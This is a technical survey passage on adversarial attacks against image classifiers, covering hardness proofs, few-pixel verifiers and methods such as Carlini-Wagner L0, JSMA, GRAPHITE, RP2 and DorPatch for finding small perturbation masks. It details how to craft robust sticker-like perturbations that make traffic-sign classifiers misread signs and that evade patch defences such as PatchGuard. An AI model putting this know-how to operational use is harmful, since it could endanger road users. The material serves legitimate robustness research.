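A smaller network gives the same result and also allows grey pixels. Each point is a pixel that starts at 0, and each edge between pixels u and v has a neuron ReLU(1 − u − v). The classifier outputs the target label when the sum of these neurons is below 1/2. If neither endpoint of an edge has changed, its neuron outputs 1 and the attack fails. If every edge has a changed endpoint, setting the changed pixels to 1 (white) brings every neuron to 0 and the attack succeeds. The pixel values are easy to choose because white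 is always at least as good as grey, and changing every pixel always works, so the only hard part is finding a small mask.

Under a fixed fill, each pixel either keeps its original value or takes the fill value. This is the same choice as in "minimum change required" when the original image is all zeros and the fill is all ones, so finding the smallest mask under a fixed fill is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Barceló and colleagues also show that a ReLU network can reproduce any Boolean circuit. A network can therefore produce the scores used in the set cover reduction, which closes the gap that the GRAPHITE theorem left for fixed fills. The network with grey pixels shows that the problem is also hard under the best perturbation.

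With a budget of k pixels out of n, trying every set takes a number of steps that grows roughly as nᵏ, but some NP-complete problems have much faster methods when k is small. Vertex cover, for instance, has one whose running time grows as 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. Barceló and colleagues study the problem "minimum change required" using a branch of complexity theory that treats k separately from the rest of the input, and find that its difficulty depends on the network's depth. For networks whose weights have few digits, and assuming that certain complexity classes differ, the problem is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6.

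### Approximate answers, and why ℓ1 is not ℓ0

Weng and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a close approximation to the size of the smallest successful attack is computationally hard when size is measured by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. Suppose the smallest successful attack has ℓ1 size r₀, and an algorithm certifies that no attack of size r or less succeeds. The algorithm's approximation ratio is r₀/r. Using a reduction from set cover, they show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

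The theorem doesn't carry over directly to masks, because the attack with the smallest ℓ1 size may not change the fewest pixels. In the vertex cover network for a triangle, which has three pixels and three edges, setting two pixels to 0.8 leaves two neurons at 0.2. Their sum of 0.4 is below 1/2, so the attack succeeds. Setting all three pixels to 0.45 leaves three neurons at 0.1 and also succeeds. The first attack changes fewer pixels, but its ℓ1 size is 1.6, compared with 1.35 for the second. For all networks of this type, a linear program finds the smallest ℓ1 attack, but finding the attack that changes the fewest pixels is NP-hard.

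We can prove a similar limit for masks by replacing the graph with a set cover problem. Each set becomes a pixel that starts at 0, and each element becomes a neuron that computes the ReLU of 1 minus the sum of the pixels whose sets contain it. The target again wins when the neurons add up to less than 1/2. By the same argument as before, the smallest successful mask has as many pixels as the smallest cover has sets. The known limit for set cover therefore makes it NP-hard to guarantee a mask within (1 − ε) ln n times the smallest size, for every fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of hidden neurons. This argument does not come from Weng and colleagues, and it applies only to masks of scattered pixels.

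These limits apply to guarantees, and a method without one can still do well. Weng and colleagues also propose two fast algorithms that certify a lower bound on the size of the smallest attack. On small networks, where the exact minimum could be computed, the bounds were two to three times smaller than that minimum, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method.

### What worst-case results leave open

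The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles and graphs, while a trained classifier gets its weights from data. The hard cases might depend on exact weights, so that a little random noise would remove the hardness. Soltanalian tests this for ReLU verification. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) shifts every weight and constant independently.

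The noise doesn't make exact verification fast in general. Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider that unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

The proof uses two kinds of 3SAT formulas: those in which some assignment satisfies every clause, and those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. Telling the two apart is still NP-hard. With 600 clauses, the highest output of Soltanalian's network is 200 for the first kind and at most 180 for the second, so a threshold of 190 is at least 10 away from either. Both this distance and the combined effect of the noise on all the weights grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level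 the distance is larger. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, which is about 0.0003 for 64 clauses.

This result makes it less plausible that hardness comes only from finely tuned weights, but it reveals little about ordinary images. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. An adversary still chooses the network, and the noise affects only its weights and constants. Every pixel can change, so the theorem also does not settle whether noise makes choosing a mask easier. None of these papers proves that finding the smallest mask is hard, or easy, for a typical photograph and a network trained on photographs.

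### Exact verification for a few pixels

Practical experience gives some idea of how hard typical cases are. Few-pixel verifiers, as noted earlier, save work by proving large sets of pixels safe, which also covers all their subsets. Shapira and colleagues describe an earlier verifier, Calzone, that uses covering designs, which are collections of large sets chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. For example, seven sets of three can cover all 21 pairs among seven points labelled A to G:

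ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF.

Calzone tries to prove that each large set of pixels is safe. If a proof fails, Calzone splits that set into smaller ones, so that every budget-sized subset is still inside at least one of them. Once a set is as small as the budget, an exact solver decides whether it is safe by working through the possible on/off states of the ReLUs. With a budget of five pixels, Calzone often failed to finish within five hours.

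CoVerD, the verifier by Shapira and colleagues, uses more efficient coverings. The best ones come from finite geometry and exist only for certain numbers of points, which don't include common image sizes. CoVerD takes a covering for a larger number of points and deletes the extra ones. If we delete points E, F and G from the example, the sets ABC, AD, BD and CD remain and still cover all six pairs among the other four points. CoVerD proved images safe 2.8 times as fast as Calzone on average at four pixels, and 5.1 times as fast at five. It also completed some proofs at six pixels, within 42 minutes.

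Both programs wasted effort by allowing every pixel in a large set to change at once, although the attacker can change only a few. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen correct this with the sorting rule for linear functions. A verifier replaces the network with linear bounds on its margin and computes how far the attacker can raise a bound. With the largest gains in the table, 0.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 0.3, changing all four pixels gains 4.4, while changing only two gains at most 3.3. If the bound started at −4, only the two-pixel calculation would prove the image safe. The change made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

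FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, also handles cases such as "at least two of the five changed pixels lie in this set, and the others may be anywhere". One proof can then cover pixel sets that don't fit inside a single large set. Of the 740 five-pixel cases mentioned earlier, FocusBranch proved 641 safe, the improved CoVerD 375, and the original CoVerD 100.

The table shows how many of the images with no known attack FocusBranch proved safe, for six of its thirteen networks. Deng and colleagues ran FocusBranch on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

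| Data and network | Neurons | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained against few-pixel attacks | 384 | 89 of 89 | 85 of 85 | 70 of 73 | 49 of 61 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 91 of 91 | 81 of 82 | 47 of 68 | 13 of 59 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 84 of 84 | 74 of 74 | 67 of 67 | 55 of 62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 68 of 68 | 54 of 60 | 32 of 54 | 4 of 47 |
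| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 4 of 5 | – | – | – |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 8 of 9 | – | – | – |

The number of neurons predicts difficulty poorly. At six pixels, FocusBranch proved far more cases on the convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 neurons than on the fully connected one with 1,000. For the CIFAR-10 network and the largest MNIST network, Deng and colleagues tested only ten images per network and stopped at three pixels, because the linear bounds were already so loose that the verifier depended heavily on the slow exact solver. Successful proofs on the largest network took 13 minutes on average.

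These budgets are far smaller than GRAPHITE's traffic-sign masks. The evidence that a smaller mask wouldn't work for those signs still comes from searches that failed to find one.

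## Starting from a full mask and removing pixels

Exact verifiers can handle masks of only up to about six pixels, so finding a small mask with more pixels than that requires a search without a guarantee. A common approach starts with a mask that covers the whole image, since an attacker who can change every pixel nearly always succeeds. The attacker then removes pixels for as long as some perturbation of those left in the mask still works.

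### The Carlini and Wagner ℓ0 attack

The best-known version of this search is in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Carlini and Wagner wanted to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first and had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Their ℓ0 attack repeatedly runs an inner attack that measures the perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length. Unlike a count of pixels, this length changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. The inner attack minimises

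‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

where f is the highest score of any other class minus the target's score, or 0 once the target is ahead. The weight c starts at 0.0001 and doubles until the attack succeeds. It starts low because a large c makes gradient descent chase the target label and neglect the size of the change.

The full attack begins with every pixel in the mask and repeats three steps:

1. Run the inner attack on the pixels in the mask, starting from the previous round's perturbation.
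2. Estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change, δᵢ, by gᵢ, the slope of f with respect to that pixel.
3. Remove the pixel with the smallest contribution from the mask.

The loop stops when the inner attack fails, and the result is the last perturbation that worked.

As printed in the paper, the third step picks the pixel with the smallest gᵢ·δᵢ, which can't be quite right. A useful pixel lowers f, so its product is negative, and the most useful pixel has the smallest product. The paper's explanation makes clear that the rule should remove the pixel that lowers f least. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, a reimplementation from Johns Hopkins University, avoids the problem by using absolute values.

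The linear classifier from the previous section shows how the loop works. Its weights on the four pixels are 1, −2, 3 and −0.5, and the attacker has to raise the margin from −3 to just above zero. The table shows how much each pixel adds to the margin in each round, assuming the inner attack finds the shortest perturbation that succeeds.

| Round | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel removed |
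|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.50 | – | 1 |
| 3 | – | 1.50 | 1.50 | – | 2 or 3 |

Pixel 3 is at its limit from the start, so pixel 2 makes up most of the difference when the loop removes the others. In the third round, removing either remaining pixel makes the next attack fail, because the other can't add 3 on its own. The loop therefore returns pixels 2 and 3, the smallest successful mask.

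A pixel contributes little if its slope is shallow or the attack barely changed it, so both factors matter when choosing which pixel to remove. When Carlini and Wagner instead removed the pixel with the smallest change, their masks were 1.5 times as large.

They describe the final mask as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that it may not be the smallest possible mask. It may not be minimal either, because the loop stops at the first removal that fails, without checking whether it could have removed a different pixel. The inner attack can also fail when a successful perturbation exists.

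Removing one pixel per round is slow on large images. According to comments in Villalba's code, the original program can remove several per round. The round ends when the program reaches a pixel with a large enough contribution, or when it has removed about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. For 784 changed pixels, that limit would be eight or nine. Removing more pixels per round saves time but is riskier, because an attack that still works without either one of two pixels may fail without both.

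### JSMA, which adds pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty mask and adding two pixels at a time (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*). At each step, it computes how the output for every class responds to every pixel. For a pair of pixels, let α be the total response of the target class and β the total response of all the other classes. JSMA considers only pairs with α above zero and β below zero, picks the one with the largest α·|β|, and turns both pixels fully white. It repeats this until the model outputs the target label or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

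JSMA uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a target response of 5 and a total response of 0.1 from the other classes, so it fails the condition on β. A second pixel has responses of −0.5 and −6 and fails the condition on α. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meet both conditions.

On MNIST, JSMA reached the chosen label in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average (about 32 of 784). Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their own attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran two versions of JSMA, one using the network's raw scores and the other using the probabilities computed from them. The table shows the average number of changes for a randomly chosen target class and for the hardest target class.

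| Attack | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 33 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, raw scores | 56 | 180 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 45 | 100 | 110 | 240 |

The MNIST columns give the cleaner comparison. On colour images, JSMA counts each channel separately, while Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels.

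One likely reason for the gap is that JSMA can't correct earlier choices. Once it turns a pixel white, the pixel stays white, even if later additions make that change unnecessary. The Carlini and Wagner attack revises every value in the mask each round, which makes it two to ten times slower than an optimised JSMA.

The speed advantage reverses on large images. A 299×299 ImageNet photograph has about 268,000 channel values, and JSMA's search over all pairs of them takes around 70 billion operations per step. Carlini and Wagner therefore recorded JSMA as failing on ImageNet, while their own attack always succeeded. Their attack changed an average of 410 pixels (under 0.5% of the image) for a random target class and 5,200 for the class the model considered least likely. It also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which raised the average number of pixels changed on MNIST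 only from 16 to 19.

Adding pixels also has a weakness when pixels work only in combination. For example, the small network reads a handwritten 3 as an 8 when two gaps are both dark. At the original image, its one ReLU is off, so the slope is zero for both gaps and JSMA has no basis for choosing either. When both gaps are dark, the ReLU is on and the slopes are nonzero for both gaps. But a removal method benefits only if it reaches such a point. Gradient descent from the original image would meet the same zero slopes, so the search may need to start elsewhere, such as at an image of the target class.

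### GRAPHITE's white-box version

Feng and colleagues adapted the Carlini and Wagner loop for their white-box version of GRAPHITE. The original stops at the first perturbation that fools the model in one view, so a small rotation could make the attack fail. The white-box version uses projected gradient descent averaged over 100 transformations as its inner attack, and continues the loop only while transform-robustness stays above 80%.

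The new loop also removes square blocks instead of individual pixels. Each block covers the area of 4×4 pixels at the classifier's 32×32 resolution, and neighbouring blocks overlap. In each round, the method removes the four blocks with the smallest gradient-times-perturbation values and runs up to 50 steps of the inner attack on what is left. Removing blocks takes fewer rounds and produces larger connected areas.

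Feng and colleagues tested this method on ten classes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Turning each class into each of the others gives 90 source-target pairs. For comparison, they optimised a perturbation inside a fixed square covering 6.88% of the image, running 200 steps with the square in each of the four corners and in the centre.

| | Removing blocks | Fixed squares |
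|---|---|---|
| Pairs above 80% transform-robustness | 84 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Average transform-robustness, all pairs | 77.5% | 10.2% |
| Average mask size, all pairs | 8.82% | 6.88% |
| Average mask size, pairs above 80% | 6.35% | 6.88% |
| Average runs of the model | 40,476 | 100,000 |

The average mask size for all pairs combines two very different groups. The figures in the table imply that the six unsuccessful pairs had masks averaging about 43% of the image. If the method never gets above 80%, it returns its first attack, which still uses the full mask. The masks for the other 84 pairs were slightly smaller than the squares.

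The fixed squares were a weak baseline because five positions cover a small part of the possible placements, and the corners of a photograph of a round or triangular sign may contain little of the sign. The squares reached 95% transform-robustness on the four pairs where they worked, compared with about 81% for the successful block masks, but the block method keeps shrinking the mask until robustness is close to the 80% limit. The experiment gives good evidence that placement matters, but it doesn't show how an irregular mask compares with a square in the best position.

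### Why the loop stalls without gradients

An attacker with hard-label access has no gradients, so can't compute gᵢ·δᵢ. Feng and colleagues first tried to keep the loop and estimate the gradients from queries. They tested three inner attacks on the same 90 pairs, using 32×32-pixel images. Each method's averages in the table cover only the pairs it solved.

| Inner attack | Pairs solved | Transform-robustness | Mask size, of 1,024 pixels | Queries |
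|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-attack | 90 | 1.5% | 244 | 920,000 |
| OPT-attack with transformations | 81 | 80.0% | 602 | 1,959,000 |
| Direct optimisation of transform-robustness | 81 | 97.9% | 991 | 5,500 |

OPT-attack, an existing hard-label method, chooses a direction in which to change the image and uses binary search to find how far to move before the label changes. This distance varies continuously with the direction, so the method can sample nearby directions to estimate how to adjust its own. It looks for an attack just across the boundary between two labels, so a slight change of view is usually enough to undo the attack. The first row counts any attack that produced the target label in at least one view.

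The second inner attack counts an image as successful only if at least 80% of its transformed versions are classified as the target label. The resulting images still fool the classifier when the view changes, but the attack needs about two million queries and a mask covering 59% of the image. Feng and colleagues also found that the attack stayed close to its starting direction, the image of the target class, which remained clearly visible in the results.

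The third directly improves transform-robustness. It is quick and reaches about 98% transform-robustness, but it leaves about 97% of the image in the mask. To estimate the gradient, it changes the perturbation slightly in a random direction and measures whether the attack succeeds on more or fewer views. When the attack already succeeds on nearly every view by a wide margin, a small change doesn't affect the result, so the estimated gradient is zero. Every pixel then has the same contribution, and the loop has no basis for choosing which to remove. This usually happened after one or two rounds.

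The stall happens because the inner attack succeeds on every view, and a success rate of 100% can't distinguish between pixels. With white-box access, an ordinary smooth loss still can, because the scores keep changing even when the label doesn't.

### The two-stage replacement

Feng and colleagues' hard-label method splits the problem into two stages. It first chooses a mask using a fixed fill, then optimises the perturbation inside it. The first stage needs no gradients because it removes whole blocks and measures the effect.

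If x_tar is the image of the target class that supplies the fill, the perturbation is δ_tar = x_tar − x. The first stage solves the joint problem with the perturbation held at that value:

minimise over M:  λ·‖M‖₀ − E_{t∼T} [ F(t(x + M·δ_tar)) = y_tar ]

subject to  E_{t∼T} [ F(t(x + M·δ_tar)) = y_tar ] ≥ tr_lo

The constraint sets a minimum transform-robustness, tr_lo, which is 65% in the main experiments. Without it, the search could end with a tiny mask whose attack succeeds too rarely for the second stage to improve it.

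The second stage keeps the mask M and improves the values:

maximise over δ:  E_{t∼T} [ F(t(x + M·δ)) = y_tar ]

The first stage starts with a mask that covers the whole sign, so the fill pastes the target image over the sign. The method then goes through three steps.

**Ranking.** The method lists the 4×4 blocks that overlap the sign. It removes one block at a time from the full mask, measures how much transform-robustness drops, and puts the block back. A small drop suggests the block is unnecessary, so the method sorts the blocks from smallest drop to largest. With n transformations and |P| blocks, this takes n·|P| queries.

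Feng and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding single blocks of the target image to the original. Transform-robustness stayed at about 0% for almost every block, so they could not usefully rank the blocks.

The coarse cut uses a binary search to find the longest run of low-ranked blocks that it can discard at once while keeping transform-robustness at 85% or more. If the full list of blocks can't reach 85%, it discards nothing. This takes only about n·log₂|P| queries. The search relies on transform-robustness never rising as more blocks are discarded. But with a fixed fill, a larger mask can do worse than a smaller one, so the search may miss a better cut.

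In the fine-removal step, the method tests the |L| blocks left after the coarse cut, in order. It permanently removes a block if doing so improves the first-stage objective without lowering transform-robustness below the floor. This step takes at most about n·|L| queries.

If mask size is measured as a fraction of the image, λ = 5 allows the method to remove a full block even when this lowers transform-robustness by as much as eight percentage points, provided transform-robustness stays above the floor.

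Suppose there are 500 blocks and 100 transformations, and 400 blocks remain after the coarse cut. Ranking takes 50,000 queries, more than the 40,000 for fine removal, which chooses the final mask. The binary search that makes the coarse cut takes only about 900.

The second stage, which Feng and colleagues call boosting, starts from the fixed fill and uses a method called randomised gradient-free optimisation. It estimates a gradient by sampling a random direction u, of length 1, inside the mask:

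ĝ = [ TR(M, δ + βu) − TR(M, δ) ] / β · u

Here TR is the estimated transform-robustness and β sets the size of the trial change. The estimate ĝ points along u if the trial change raises TR and in the opposite direction if it lowers TR. The method averages ten of these estimates and moves δ along the result. (The paper prints a minus sign in this update, which would lower transform-robustness, though its stated aim is to raise it.) Measuring TR at the starting point and at ten trial changes, each over 100 transformations, takes 1,100 queries, so the budget of 20,000 allows about 18 updates.

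Boosting works only if small changes to the perturbation produce small, measurable changes in success. Feng and colleagues checked this on three attacks against a Stop sign, using 1,000 transformations. A trial change of length 1, the size used in boosting, never changed transform-robustness by more than 5.6 percentage points, which supports their view that the objective is nearly continuous. But the sampling error with 100 independently drawn transformations is nearly as large, which suggests that individual estimates are noisy. Using the same transformations for both measurements would reduce the error.

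### Results on 1,806 pairs

Across all 1,806 pairs of original and target classes in GTSRB (43 × 42), the two-stage method averaged 77.8% transform-robustness with masks of 170.3 pixels, or 16.6% of the image, and used about 126,000 queries per pair. The second baseline had similar transform-robustness, but its masks were more than three times as large and it used about fifteen times as many queries. The comparison is approximate because the baselines ran on only 90 pairs and their averages exclude failures.

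Results varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 122 pixels in mask size. The attack had particular trouble with triangular signs. In Feng and colleagues' results for the ten-class subset, 27 attacks start from one of the three triangular signs. In 14 of these, the mask apparently never shrank; its size matches that in other attacks on the same sign that made no progress (398 pixels for two of the signs and 436 for the third). Transform-robustness in these 14 attacks ranged from 0% to 84%.

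Feng and colleagues explain that a round or octagonal target doesn't fit inside a triangle, so the pasted image starts with a low success rate and the floor blocks further removals. In the 84% case, boosting eventually found a much better perturbation for the full mask. It may then have been possible to remove pixels, but the method had already finished choosing the mask.

Allowing the starting mask to extend beyond the sign raised average transform-robustness to 86.7% and reduced the average final mask from 170.3 pixels to 147.1. The final mask was probably smaller because more of the target image fitted inside the larger starting mask, so the attack began with a higher success rate and could give up more of it as pixels were removed. The larger search took about 149,000 queries.

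Masks made of separate pieces are also a problem for defences designed for a single patch. PatchGuard, for example, limits how much of the image each internal feature can depend on, then discards features with suspiciously large values. Against a CIFAR-10 model with this defence, Feng and colleagues averaged 72.5% transform-robustness over 50 random pairs, with masks of about 169 pixels. They used milder transformations than for the traffic signs.

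### Does the ranking help?

Feng and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation because it puts the blocks in random order. A random order doesn't group the dispensable blocks at one end, so they dropped the coarse cut and used only fine removal. They ran this version on all 1,806 pairs, along with a minimal version that used random order and only one transformation.

| Version | Transform-robustness | Mask size in pixels | Queries |
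|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked blocks with coarse cut | 77.8% | 170.3 | 126,000 |
| Random order, no coarse cut | 76.4% | 175.9 | 62,100 |
| Random order, one transformation | 19.9% | 113.0 | 572 |

Random order lowers transform-robustness by 1.4 percentage points and adds 5.6 pixels, about 3% of the mask, but halves the number of queries. The ranking and the coarse cut together therefore contribute little. Most of the reduction must come from fine removal, which tests each block against the current mask.

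A plausible reason is that the ranking measures each block's drop against the full mask, where overlapping neighbours and other parts of the target image can compensate for the missing block. By the time fine removal reaches a block, many of those neighbours may be gone, so the original measurement is out of date. Sampling error can also change the order of blocks whose true drops differ by only a point or two.

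The benefit may be larger on particular pairs than the averages show, but Feng and colleagues don't report how the two versions compare pair by pair. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the coarse cut. Still, someone measuring robustness with a limited number of queries could run two random orders with about as many queries as one ranked search and keep the better mask, though Feng and colleagues didn't test this.

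The number of transformations matters much more than the order. The minimal version found an attack with some transform-robustness for 1,665 of the 1,806 pairs, using only about 570 queries each. But on average, these attacks worked in a fifth of views. The masks were smaller because more blocks can be removed when a mask has to work in only one view.

### How greedy removal gets stuck

A removal method can return a larger mask than necessary even when it measures every score perfectly. In the five-set instance from the NP-completeness proof, S₁ and S₂ together cover all four elements. Suppose we start with all five sets and remove any set whose elements the others still cover. We can remove S₁, because S₃ and S₄ contain its elements, and then S₂, because S₃ and S₅ contain its elements. Of the remaining sets, only S₃ contains elements 1 and 3, only S₄ contains 2, and only S₅ contains 4, so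 we can't remove any more and end with three sets instead of two.

GRAPHITE's ranking would not prevent this. Each element belongs to exactly two sets, so removing any one set from the full collection leaves every element covered. All five drops are therefore zero, and the sets tie in the ranking. Of the 120 possible removal orders, 56 leave S₁ and S₂, and the other 64 leave three sets.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose one set contains all 100 elements and 100 other sets each contain a different element. If we remove the large set first, we have to keep all the small ones, so the cover is 100 times the smallest possible size. The greedy method that adds sets would pick the large one immediately. But it depends on measuring how many elements each set covers, and GRAPHITE's test of adding single blocks almost never showed partial progress of this kind.

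Repeating the removal in different random orders helps in both examples. With 101 sets, a random order fails only if the large set comes first, which has a probability of 1 in 101. With five sets, there is only about a 4% chance that five independent random orders all miss the best cover. Larger problems can have far more ways to get stuck, and neither example gives a general guarantee.

Gradients can also break the tie. The previous section turned set cover into a ReLU network in which each set is a pixel that starts at 0. For the five-set instance, the shortest successful perturbation raises pixels 1, 2 and 3 to about 0.5, and pixels 4 and 5 to about 0.25. Pixels 1 and 2 never have the smallest contribution while any of the others remain, so the Carlini and Wagner rule keeps them and finds the two-pixel mask. The rule can't find the smallest mask on every network of this type unless P =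 NP, because the inner attack on these networks is a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly, and the loop runs it at most once per pixel.

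## Letting the mask take fractional values, then rounding it

Greedy removal drops a few pixels from the mask at a time and never restores them. An attacker with white-box access can avoid this by letting each pixel's mask value range between zero and one, which is called a relaxation, so that gradient descent can adjust all the values at once. The solution usually contains many fractional values, so the attacker rounds them to zero or one, then optimises the perturbation again within the resulting mask.

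### RP2 and the ℓ1 penalty

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced an early method of this kind, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It looks for the perturbation to a traffic sign that minimises

λ·‖M·δ‖ₚ + E[ J(x + M·δ, y_tar) ]

J is a loss that falls as the model's output gets closer to the target label, and E averages it over photographs of the sign and simulated variations of them. A term that favours printable colours is left out here.

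Eykholt and colleagues solve this problem twice. The first time, the mask covers the whole sign and the penalty is the ℓ1 norm. They then place a smaller mask over the regions where the changes concentrate and compute a new perturbation inside it, this time with an ℓ2 penalty.

The ℓ1 norm can replace the count of changed pixels because it keeps the change to many pixels at exactly zero. The penalty rises by λ per unit of change, however small the change is, so a pixel stays unchanged unless changing it lowers the loss faster than that. A squared ℓ2 penalty has almost no slope near zero, so nearly every useful pixel gets some change. In the earlier linear classifier with weights 1, −2, 3 and −0.5, the shortest ℓ2 attack changes all four pixels. The attack with the smallest ℓ1 norm changes only pixels 2 and 3, by 0.75 and 0.5, and those two pixels are also the smallest successful mask.

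The two can differ because ℓ1 favours pixels with a large effect per unit of change, even if they have little room to change. Suppose we add a fifth pixel with a weight of 4 that can change by only 0.1. The smallest ℓ1 attack now uses three pixels: the fifth adds 0.4 to the margin, pixel 3 adds 1.5, and a change of 0.55 to pixel 2 adds the remaining 1.1. Discarding every change below 0.2 leaves the right mask but a margin of −0.4, so the attack fails. Optimising again inside the mask fixes this by increasing the change to pixel 2 to slightly more than 0.75.

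In RP2, a person rounds the mask. *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* (2020) points out that the ℓ1 result has to be edited by hand before it looks like stickers. The shape chosen may affect how well the attack works. Eykholt and colleagues photographed altered Stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. An abstract pattern produced the target label in all 15, but a mask shaped like graffiti did so in only 10. They suggest the graffiti may not have matched the vulnerable regions, though testing one sign of each kind isn't enough to establish this.

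The code for finding the sticker positions isn't public, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused the published positions for Stop signs. Results reported for RP2 may therefore reflect only its second pass.

### DorPatch: a fractional mask over groups of pixels

He, Ma and colleagues, in *DorPatch* (2024), automate the choice by relaxing the mask itself. Their attacked image is a blend of the original and a pattern Δ, which holds replacement pixel values:

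x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

In the notation used so far, δ = Δ − x. Each mask value can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and works like the opacity of a sticker. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, a pattern value of 1 and a mask value of 0.25, its blended brightness is 0.4. He et al. take the separation of mask and pattern from SAPF, a method that updates both together.

To get pieces large enough to handle, they divide the image into squares of 7×7 pixels and penalise each square as a group. If M_l contains the mask values in group l, the penalty is

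L_grp = Σ_l ‖M_l‖₂

This is the group lasso, named after the lasso, a statistical method with an ℓ1 penalty. It adds up the Euclidean lengths of the groups without squaring them. A group therefore stays at zero unless including it lowers the loss fast enough, just as a single pixel does under ℓ1. The penalty also favours putting mask values in the same group. For example, four pixels that each have a mask value of 0.25 add 0.5 to the penalty if they share a group, but 1 if they are all in different groups. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) had already applied group penalties to the perturbation, while DorPatch applies one to the mask.

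The first stage minimises L_adv + λ₁·L_grp, where L_adv is a margin loss of the kind Carlini and Wagner used. DorPatch adds other terms for appearance and for defeating defences, but the two-stage scheme doesn't depend on them. The weight λ₁ starts at zero. Once the attack first succeeds, the method adjusts λ₁ repeatedly, multiplying it by 1.2 when the attack succeeds and dividing it by 1.3 when it fails. These changes cancel out when the attack succeeds at about 59% of the adjustments, so the first stage tends to end close to the border between success and failure, with little margin for the effects of rounding.

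To round the mask, He and colleagues add up the mask values in each group, set the groups with the highest totals to one until they reach the budget, and set the rest to zero. A 224×224 image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 1,024 such groups, and a budget of 3% of the pixels allows 30 of them. The second stage freezes this mask and optimises the pattern inside it. With the mask fixed, the group penalty is constant and drops out of the objective. Each stage runs for up to 5,000 iterations.

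The totals measure importance imperfectly. A black pixel becomes mid-grey if its mask value is 1 and its pattern is mid-grey, or if its mask value is 0.5 and its pattern is white. The group penalty is lower for the second option, so a low mask value can go with a large change. The Carlini and Wagner rule avoids this ambiguity by multiplying the actual change by the gradient.

He and colleagues compared DorPatch with four other attacks, including RP2 and LaVAN, on undefended ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images that the models had classified correctly. Their version of RP2 is automated and places regions of at least 7×7 pixels where the ℓ1 perturbation concentrates. LaVAN optimises a single patch at a randomly chosen position. The table shows the share of images that the model still classified correctly under RP2, LaVAN and DorPatch.

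| Budget | Random position (LaVAN) | ℓ1-guided regions (RP2) | DorPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of pixels | 6.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| 6% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| 12% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The comparison between RP2 and LaVAN is more informative, because He and colleagues describe the two as solving the same problem once the mask is in place. The ℓ1-guided mask does better at the smaller budgets, but at 3% even a random position works on about 94% of images, so a better mask can't improve the result much. RP2 can also split its mask into several pieces, so the test doesn't separate the effect of position from that of shape. DorPatch does slightly worse, but its patterns have to meet extra requirements, so this doesn't show that its masks are worse. He and colleagues tested DorPatch without several of its components, but never without the group penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

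### Thresholding optimised noise

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, use a simpler version with no separate mask variable. They start with zero noise and optimise it within the sign. The loss combines progress towards the target label, an ℓ1 penalty and a penalty on differences between colour channels. They then threshold the noise to obtain the mask.

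The second phase discards the old noise and restarts from zero inside the mask. At each step, it applies random rotations, shifts and changes in brightness and saturation, so that the new noise works in more than one view. Pavlitska and colleagues describe these transformations only for the second phase. If the mask is chosen from a single view, it may leave out pixels that matter in other views, and the second phase can't add them back. Pavlitska and colleagues also describe an ℓ2 penalty for this phase but list its weight as zero.

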